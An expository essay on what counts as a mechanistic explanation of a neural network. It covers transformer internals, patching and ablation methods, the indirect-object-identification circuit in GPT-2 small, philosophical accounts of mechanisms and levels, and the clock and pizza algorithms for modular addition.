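# What counts as a mechanistic theory of a neural network

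## What do interpretability researchers look at inside a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. The field exists because of how people build these networks. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its predictions fit the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone who wants to know how the finished network gets its answers therefore has to work it out from the weights and from the activations, the numbers each part produces as the network runs.

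Researchers in the field agree on that much, but they disagree about which parts a good explanation should name, how finely it should describe them, how much it may leave out, and what would show that it is right. They also disagree about when explanations of single behaviours in single networks would add up to a theory, meaning general claims from which explanations of many behaviours or many networks follow. These disputes are hard to follow without some technical background.

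### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most current work is on the transformer, the architecture behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a piece of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

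Each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each block takes in the current vector at each position, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

(Here the MLP block takes in the sum of the first two terms.) The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every block. A final matrix turns the sum at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Transformers also rescale the stream at several points, which is called layer normalisation, but most analyses leave this out.

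Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block has several attention heads that run in parallel; GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. At a given position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query well get large weights, and the head "attends" to them. The head then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Researchers can therefore study where a head takes information from separately from what information it moves.

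The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the list by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the long list is the activation of one neuron.

Because blocks only add to the stream, a researcher can pick out one head's term in the final sum and compute its direct effect, meaning how much it raised the logit of a given word. Later blocks also take the head's output as input, so its total effect can be quite different from its direct effect.

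### Probing, ablation and patching

In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict some property from a layer's activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but probing alone does not show whether the network uses it.

Researchers also intervene on networks. In an ablation, they remove a part and see how the network's output changes. The crudest way is to set the part's output to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later parts may depend on the usual average value. Many researchers therefore replace the part's output with its average over a dataset.

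Activation patching is more precise, since it replaces an activation with the one the same part produced on a different input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every part of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the experiment won't reveal parts that handle the language or the grammar. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian version would instead reveal the parts that track language.

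The direction of the swap also matters. A researcher can put a good activation into a failing run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, or a bad one into a working run to test whether the behaviour needs it. If a part C needs both A and B to work, restoring A alone doesn't restore C, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A alone has no effect on C because B still works. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out, for idealised pairs of connected sites, which interactions a researcher cannot detect by patching one site at a time.

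### Features, circuits and the reverse-engineering programme

People tried to take networks apart piece by piece before 2020, but the modern form of this work comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. Most interpretability work at the time looked for simple accounts of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed studying single neurons and even single weights, much as early microscopists studied cells. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They offered these both as empirical claims and as advice on useful ways to understand a network. Later disagreements often arise because some people have the empirical claims in mind and others the advice.

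In that essay, a *feature* is a number computed from the input. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which may be just one neuron. The main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, including that setting the weights by hand largely reproduced their behaviour. Researchers have since proposed other definitions. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour related to it, but they don't specify its geometrical form.

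A *circuit* is a connected subset of the network's parts that carries out some task. In InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by combining wheel detectors at the bottom of its receptive field with window detectors at the top. The nodes of this circuit are features and the edges are weights. Some researchers instead use whole components, such as attention heads, as the nodes.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues had found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found that the layer after a car detector spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular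 ones. Overlap causes interference, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a nonlinear readout can suppress most of it if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that researchers train to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *h* as a sum of learned directions weighted by *z*. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

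‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous entries in *z*, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate each entry and try to name what it stands for. What such entries really are is one of the disputes.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the programme to transformers and compared the goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads raise B's score as the next token when A appears again. The researchers made much less progress with MLP layers, and they called this a major weakness of the work.

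### One example: indirect object identification

The following year, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a behaviour of a real language model from input to output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gives "Mary", the indirect object, a higher score than "John". They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and 100 first names. Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the other. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

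A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads in seven groups carry out these steps.

| Group | Heads | What the group is said to do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
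| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

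The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so they developed "path patching", which lets the change reach only one chosen destination and holds the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no right answer. Patching each head's path to the logits identified the name movers. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed name vectors through their weights. The same name appeared among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They then patched paths into the name movers' queries, which identified the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process back towards the input.

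Perhaps the most convincing experiment tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues distinguished two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and patched in activations from sentences that reversed one or both. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one. With both reversed, it fell to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". An ablation can show only that a part matters, but this experiment also tested the claim about what the signal contains, and the answer changed in the direction that claim implied.

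Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the copying. They guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, had made the model robust to such losses, but they did not establish the cause.

They then tested the circuit as a whole. To measure its faithfulness, they replaced every head outside it with that head's average output on the sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference dropped by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. To test completeness, they checked whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model reduced performance equally. It did when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to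 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups in no obvious pattern. A third test, for minimality, confirmed that every head made some difference, though the weakest contributed only about 1%.

The account also suggested a way to make the model answer wrongly. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model rank "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

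The account did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads, first described as predicting repeated text, supply a position signal. The largest gap is the MLP layers. Removing the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any single later one had little effect, but removing all of them together lowered the difference to −1.1. The faithfulness test left every MLP running, so the 87% score is for the 26 heads plus all twelve MLP layers, whose role in the task nobody had described.

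### What the example leaves open

Wang and colleagues built their account out of attention heads because the task requires moving information between positions, which heads do. That is a sensible reason, but it does not show that the network divides naturally into heads. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that it does, because single heads, like single neurons, can respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may extend over several layers.

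Researchers haven't settled on a level of description either. The three-step recipe, the diagram of 26 heads and the weight matrices inside each head all describe the same behaviour. The recipe could also describe a network with entirely different wiring. The matrices are exact, but few people would feel they understood anything from reading them.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, which makes it more faithful than the circuit they published. They preferred the larger circuit because it held up better when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but both failed about equally badly under the worst-case search.

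It is also unclear whether 87% is enough. The figure holds for 15 sentence templates, one choice of replacement activations and one way of scoring the answer. That may satisfy someone who wants to know roughly how GPT-2 small picks the name, but someone who needs to predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar sentence has reason to worry. In the example about Mary's good day, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern the published analysis did not cover.

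## What makes an explanation mechanistic?

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" by identifying 26 attention heads, describing what each group of heads does, and tracing how information passes between the groups. Philosophers of science have studied explanations of this form in biology and neuroscience since the 1990s, and several now argue that interpretability researchers give, or should give, explanations of this kind.

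### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

A standard definition, from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), is that a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. In a nerve cell, the entities include ion channels, and their activities include opening and closing. In GPT-2 small, the entities might be attention heads, and their activities might be attending and copying. The starting condition would be a prompt, and the end condition would be a set of logits. A list of parts that correlate with a behaviour doesn't describe a mechanism, and neither does a formula that predicts the behaviour without saying what produces it.

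Bechtel and Richardson, two philosophers of biology, described how scientists find mechanisms. Scientists break a behaviour into simpler operations (decomposition) and assign each operation to a part of the system (localisation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* calls both methods reverse engineering, a term interpretability researchers also use. Both methods assume that the system divides up in a convenient way, which may be wrong, and scientists often have to revise their first breakdown.

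In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) distinguishes functional decomposition, which divides a system into operations, from structural decomposition, which divides it into physical parts. Rabiza expects a finished explanation to match the operations to the parts. In the GPT-2 example they matched only partly, because the search through the attention heads also found negative name movers, which correspond to no step in the three-step recipe.

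### Does an attention head belong to the mechanism?

Scientists also need a way to tell the parts of a mechanism from things that are merely nearby. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing what the part does changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. The second requirement is meant to exclude background conditions, such as a beating heart in the case of reading. Stopping someone's heart stops them reading, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism for reading because starting to read has very little effect on it.

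In *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, Craver (2002) sorts experiments that relate a mechanism's parts to the whole into three kinds. Scientists can interfere with a part and observe the whole, stimulate a part and observe the whole, or activate the whole and observe a part. Interpretability researchers do all three when they ablate attention heads, patch activations from successful runs into failing ones, and record what heads do during a task.

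A name mover is a head that seems to copy the remaining name to the output. A researcher can test one from below by removing it and measuring the logit difference. They can test it from above by changing "John gave a drink to" into "Mary gave a drink to" and checking whether the head's attention moves from "Mary" to "John".

The test from below can easily miss the head. Backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, so removing just one could look harmless. *The Hydra Effect (2023)* reported similar compensation between whole layers. Ablation can miss a part that matters even without compensation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations (2026)* gives constructed cases in which several components carry the same information. Patching any one of them flips the model's decision, but ablating any one doesn't, so whether a researcher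 counts the component as part of the mechanism depends on which method they use.

Ablation can also make a component look more essential than it is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a region involved in song, the birds' singing broke down at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream. Ablating part of a network is similar to this sudden silencing. Removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small reversed the sign of the logit difference. That layer may help to work out the answer, or the later layers may be unable to function without their usual input.

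The test from above has the opposite problem, because almost any part of the network passes it. Changing a name in the prompt changes nearly every later activation, including many that have nothing to do with choosing a name. The test is informative only if the researcher predicts how the head should change. Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation can show that a part is relevant, but to establish its role, a researcher has to say what operation it performs and predict which later quantities should change and which shouldn't. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), describe an ablation study as a test of a model with only three variables, namely the input, the output and whether the part is intact. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) nevertheless calls head ablation the strongest available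 method for establishing causal relationships in networks. That seems too generous, since Wang and colleagues learned more by reversing the signal from the S-inhibition heads than they could have by removing them.

Philosophers also objected that Craver's test uses a theory of causation to define something other than causation, since causes are distinct from their effects but a part isn't distinct from its whole. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) rejected this objection in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* and offered a revised account. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, consider the objection to the original test decisive and also dispute the revision. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* grants that the revised account is coherent but argues that it reduces being part of a mechanism to causal mediation, which means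 lying on the causal path between the mechanism's start and end.

That reduction does little harm for neural networks. A head computes its output between the prompt and the logits, and patching tests whether it carries the prompt's influence to the logits. But half a head, a pair of heads, or a direction spread over a whole layer could also carry that influence. Craver's test can therefore show that a candidate part matters, but not that the researcher has picked the right candidates.

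### A four-part definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) drew on this tradition to define mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as part of the field if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the network itself, which turns tokens into probabilities, but not the surrounding system that samples words, calls tools or combines several models. An explanation based on patching heads in GPT-2 small and measuring its logits is model-level, but one based on reading a model's written chain of thought is not, because the system produces that text by repeatedly sampling tokens and feeding them back in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field settled on this boundary through historical accident. They also see a drawback, since people deal with whole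 systems, and an explanation of the network alone may not be much help in understanding a system with a complicated structure around it.

An *ontic* explanation refers to real things inside the model. An explanation in terms of particular attention heads is ontic, since anyone can locate their weights and record their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of an explanation that isn't ontic is Varma and colleagues' (2023) account of why small networks that memorise their training data can, much later, suddenly start to do well on new examples. Varma and colleagues proposed that the circuit that generalises is more efficient, because it produces equally large logits with smaller weights, and training favours small weights. It is debatable whether this fails to be ontic, since the circuits are real and researchers can measure their weights. But the explanation lacks a step-by-step account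 of how the network computes anything, so the next condition seems a better reason to exclude it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a *causal-mechanistic* explanation to follow a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. They exclude explanations that appeal only to a part's purpose or to a general law. Path patching is suited to tracing a causal chain. Probing alone is not enough, because the network may never use the information that a probe finds. Taken literally, the no-gaps requirement would rule out almost every published circuit, including the GPT-2 account, which leaves the MLP layers unexplained.

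Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations (2025)*, says that a *falsifiable* explanation yields testable predictions. The GPT-2 account is falsifiable because it implied that repeating the other name would cause errors, which Wang and colleagues tested. If a researcher names a neuron after what the images that activate it most have in common, that explanation may not be falsifiable unless the researcher also says which images should not activate the neuron.

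### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Few researchers use the word this strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses in the literature:

- research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- any research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community;
- any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

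Suppose a linguist with no ties to the mechanistic interpretability community trains a probe to detect nouns in a model's activations. The study is mechanistic under the broad technical definition, or if the word covers all of interpretability, but not under the causal definition or if the word refers only to that community's work.

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The contrast made sense in computer vision, but when circuit researchers turned to language models around 2021, others had already been studying the internals of those models for years, using probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newcomers often reinvented these methods, and that the label came to indicate who wrote a paper more than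 which methods it used.

Some researchers have proposed an even narrower definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. It would exclude most early work in the field, including the work on induction heads, because a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads retrieve into a prediction. Researchers have not used the term more narrowly since. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and they note that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic.

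### The case for borrowing from philosophy and biology

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate complex networks as biologists investigate organisms. Most work on explainable AI produces separate tools for different purposes, such as a map of which words or pixels influenced one decision. Kästner and Crook think this leaves out how the system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and similar mistakes easy to predict.

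Kästner and Crook's main case is the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah's team grouped neurons by what they respond to, then followed the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They used artificial images to rule out that the neurons respond only to certain curved objects. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few sentences. The team also reproduced the neurons by setting the weights by hand, which Kästner and Crook regard as a severe test, meaning one that a wrong account would probably have failed. That is fair, but the circuit lies in the first five layers of a network that, as Rabiza notes, has 22 layers and more than five million parameters. The case shows that the strategy can work, but we can't tell from it how often the strategy will succeed.

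Rabiza also asks whether a neural network is a mechanism. Craver holds that a full mechanistic explanation includes the relevant physical details. But a network is a mathematical description that computers carry out by multiplying matrices, and no component on the chip corresponds to a particular neuron. Rabiza replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which describes what the parts do and leaves out the hardware. The hardware rarely helps explain why a model gave a certain answer, though it matters for other questions, such as whether the model runs fast enough on a phone.

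Buijsman takes the opposite view in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. He argues that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, which have no causes, so explanations of them are not causal. No experiment seems able to decide between the two views. If a researcher overwrites an activation and the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", one philosopher can call the activation a cause and another can say that the researcher has evaluated a different function, but both would make the same predictions.

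In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) offer two pieces of advice from the literature on mechanisms. First, researchers should not treat studying a network's behaviour as an inferior rival to studying its internals. Biologists usually begin by carefully describing what a system does and where it breaks down, which narrows the range of possible mechanisms. Second, researchers should not assume that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which are the real parts, and Williams and colleagues suggest judging a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

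They also give examples of philosophers changing how researchers run experiments. Early studies of introspection in language models measured only whether the models' reports about themselves were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model could produce accurate reports from its general knowledge of similar systems. A later study therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. This is good evidence that philosophers can help design experiments, but weaker evidence for the account of mechanisms, since the useful idea came from the philosophy of mind.

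### Are there explanations inside networks, and could people understand them?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further than the other philosophers and hold that networks that generalise contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. To do well on new data, a network has to exploit regularities in its training data. Regularities allow a short description to replace a long list of observations, as an equation and a starting position can replace a table of a pendulum's movements. So training should leave structure inside the network, and a description of that structure would explain what the network does.

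The 87% Wang and colleagues reported measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want *explanatory faithfulness*, which also compares the explanation's intermediate steps with the network's. If *x*ᵢ is the network's activation at layer *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the activation the explanation implies, the explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at every layer.

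The weak version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hypothesis is true but uninformative, since the network's computation produces its output and an exact copy of the weights would match every activation. The more interesting version is that a much shorter account would match the activations nearly as well and help a person understand the network. The curve detectors support this version for one circuit. The argument from compression doesn't establish it in general because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

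They also hold that the implicit explanation is unique. A footnote refers to an argument for this, but the cross-reference is blank in the published version. Williams and colleagues would reject the claim, since they think different purposes call for different ways of dividing the same network.

Even if the explanations exist, people might not be able to understand them. A network could depend on "alien concepts" that matter to its computation but that no one can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can understand the explanations the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form, most of it. They explicitly offer no argument for either form. They present the principle as something the field needs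 and leave others to define the complexity class.

Without that definition, nobody can test the strong form. If researchers fail to explain a layer, an optimist can answer that they haven't found the right concepts yet. The weak form is easier to work with, because researchers could measure how much of a network's behaviour their explanations account for. But a low score today might still reflect poor methods. Kästner and Crook are optimistic because scientists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar systems, and Olah's team borrowed the idea of recurring "motifs" from systems biology. Rabiza is more doubtful, and points out that methods for explaining networks often pick out subtle statistical features that people may not be able to grasp.

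Ayonrinde and Jaburi probably overstate how much the field depends on the principle. If people could understand only a third of what a network does, the weak form of the principle would be false, but that third might include the part someone needs to fix.

### Explanations that don't list parts

Other kinds of explanation don't depend on finding the right parts. One describes how the state of a whole network changes over time. For example, a recurrent network, which updates the same neurons at each step, might have to remember which of two signals came last. Its activity might settle into one of two stable patterns, with each signal pushing it towards a different one. This explains how the network remembers, and it would hold for many different arrangements of neurons. Hu and colleagues accept such paths of activity as a possible object of mechanistic explanation, alongside neurons, features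 and circuits.

Mechanists distinguish models that capture a system's causal structure from models that only describe its behaviour. If the variables in a dynamical model correspond to nothing in the network, researchers can't use the model to predict what would happen if they changed part of the network. When the variables do correspond to something, the model describes organised activity, which a mechanist can accept as a mechanism with large parts. An experiment on mice that Hu and colleagues discuss fits this view. Before a planned movement, both sides of a region of the mouse's cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side, its activity went off course but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Tracking the activity revealed the recovery, and comparing the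 effects of silencing one side and both showed that each side can restore the other.

The reply is less convincing for explanations that appeal to the overall pattern of connections. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe graceful degradation, in which a network's performance declines gradually as researchers damage more of it. An explanation of this might cite how widely the network spreads its information, and would hardly depend on which neurons are involved. Rabiza recommends considering such topological explanations when a network can't be divided into parts, though he gives no worked example for a language model. Kästner and Crook answer that systems can be more or less decomposable, and that only serious attempts to decompose neural networks will show how decomposable they are.

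Explanations by optimality, such as the one about circuit efficiency, address why training produced a circuit that generalises instead of one that memorises. A complete diagram of the generalising circuit would show how the network gets its answers, but not why training produced it. A mechanist can reply that this question concerns the network's history and not how it works now. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning (2026)* proposes to divide the work in much the same way. It describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and leaves it to a mathematical theory of training to explain how and why mechanisms form.

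## At what level should a network be explained?

A mechanist can accept an account of large-scale activity as readily as one of single neurons, so the idea of a mechanism doesn't settle how finely researchers should describe a network. They usually discuss this as a choice between levels of explanation, but "level" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

### Marr's levels and levels of parts

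The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which people can explain a system that processes information:

- *computational*: what problem the system solves, and why;
- *algorithmic*: how the system represents the problem, and what steps it takes to solve it;
- *implementation*: how something physical carries out those steps.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level it adds prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the items go through. The machine could add in binary or in base ten, using either gears or transistors.

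Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* and place neurons, weights and circuits at the implementation level. The algorithmic level is less straightforward. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation of the activations, a researcher can say only that the vectors are the representations and running the network is the algorithm. That description fits every network and explains nothing, so an algorithmic explanation also requires knowing what the vectors stand for.

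For Craver and other mechanists, a mechanism's working parts are at a lower level than the mechanism itself, so an attention head is at a lower level than the circuit it belongs to. Marr's levels, by contrast, are different descriptions of the same thing, and all three of his questions can be asked about a whole network, one head or one neuron. Moving from a circuit to its heads is therefore a step down in Craver's sense, but the claim that a head copies names is still mostly about what the head computes, not how its weights compute it.

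### A network that adds on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition make good test cases because we know exactly what problem they solve. The network receives two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1 and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. With *p* = 12 this is clock arithmetic, in which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with *p* = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and much later began to answer the rest correctly. They then worked out the algorithm in the finished network, which uses a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, the network does the following for each frequency:

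1. The embedding turns *a* into the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine the two points, using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar one for the sine. This adds the two angles.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

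The network adds up these scores over all its frequencies. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. But a different wrong answer comes second at each frequency, so the right answer's total is clearly higher than any other.

The evidence for this account comes largely from the weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed that the embedding matrix has only six significant frequencies, and that later parts of the network use five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix from the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, they got the predicted sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*), which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.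 Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks may solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant, always giving the two numbers equal weight. Both networks, trained with *p* = 59, answered every question correctly and placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer seemed to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method that Zhong and colleagues named the "clock" algorithm. That algorithm requires multiplying the two inputs together, which constant attention can't do. The constant-attention network instead used what they called the "pizza" algorithm.

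The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face with 12 hours, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the direction of half past twelve, at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in that direction too, though much closer to the centre. In fact the midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on one line through the centre, at 15 degrees on one side and 195 on the other. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The MLP can do this doubling with simple nonlinear functions, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The score for a candidate *c* then comes out as

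|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where the second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks to zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do, because their midpoint is then the centre itself and has no direction. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre as well, so one circle can't tell the two sums apart.

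| Marr's level | "Clock" network | "Pizza" network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adds *a* and *b* modulo 59 | Adds *a* and *b* modulo 59 |
| Algorithmic | Adds two angles | Averages two points, then doubles the angle |
| Implementation | Attention helps to multiply the inputs | Attention averages the inputs, and MLP neurons do the doubling |

The computational description, that both networks add correctly, isn't enough to predict how each responds to an intervention. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the embeddings, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for some values of *a* − *b*, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on *a* − *b*.

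The algorithmic description leaves things out too. The step in which the MLP doubles the angle was a black box until Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons do it. Each neuron responds to the midpoint's angle with its own offset φ, and its output weights use almost exactly twice that offset. Summing over many neurons with evenly spread offsets approximates an integral:

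∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and φ goes once around the circle. Each neuron adds one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. This explains the MLP in terms of its parts, but it also describes an algorithm. The same computation can therefore be an implementation detail to someone studying the whole network and an algorithm to someone studying one layer.

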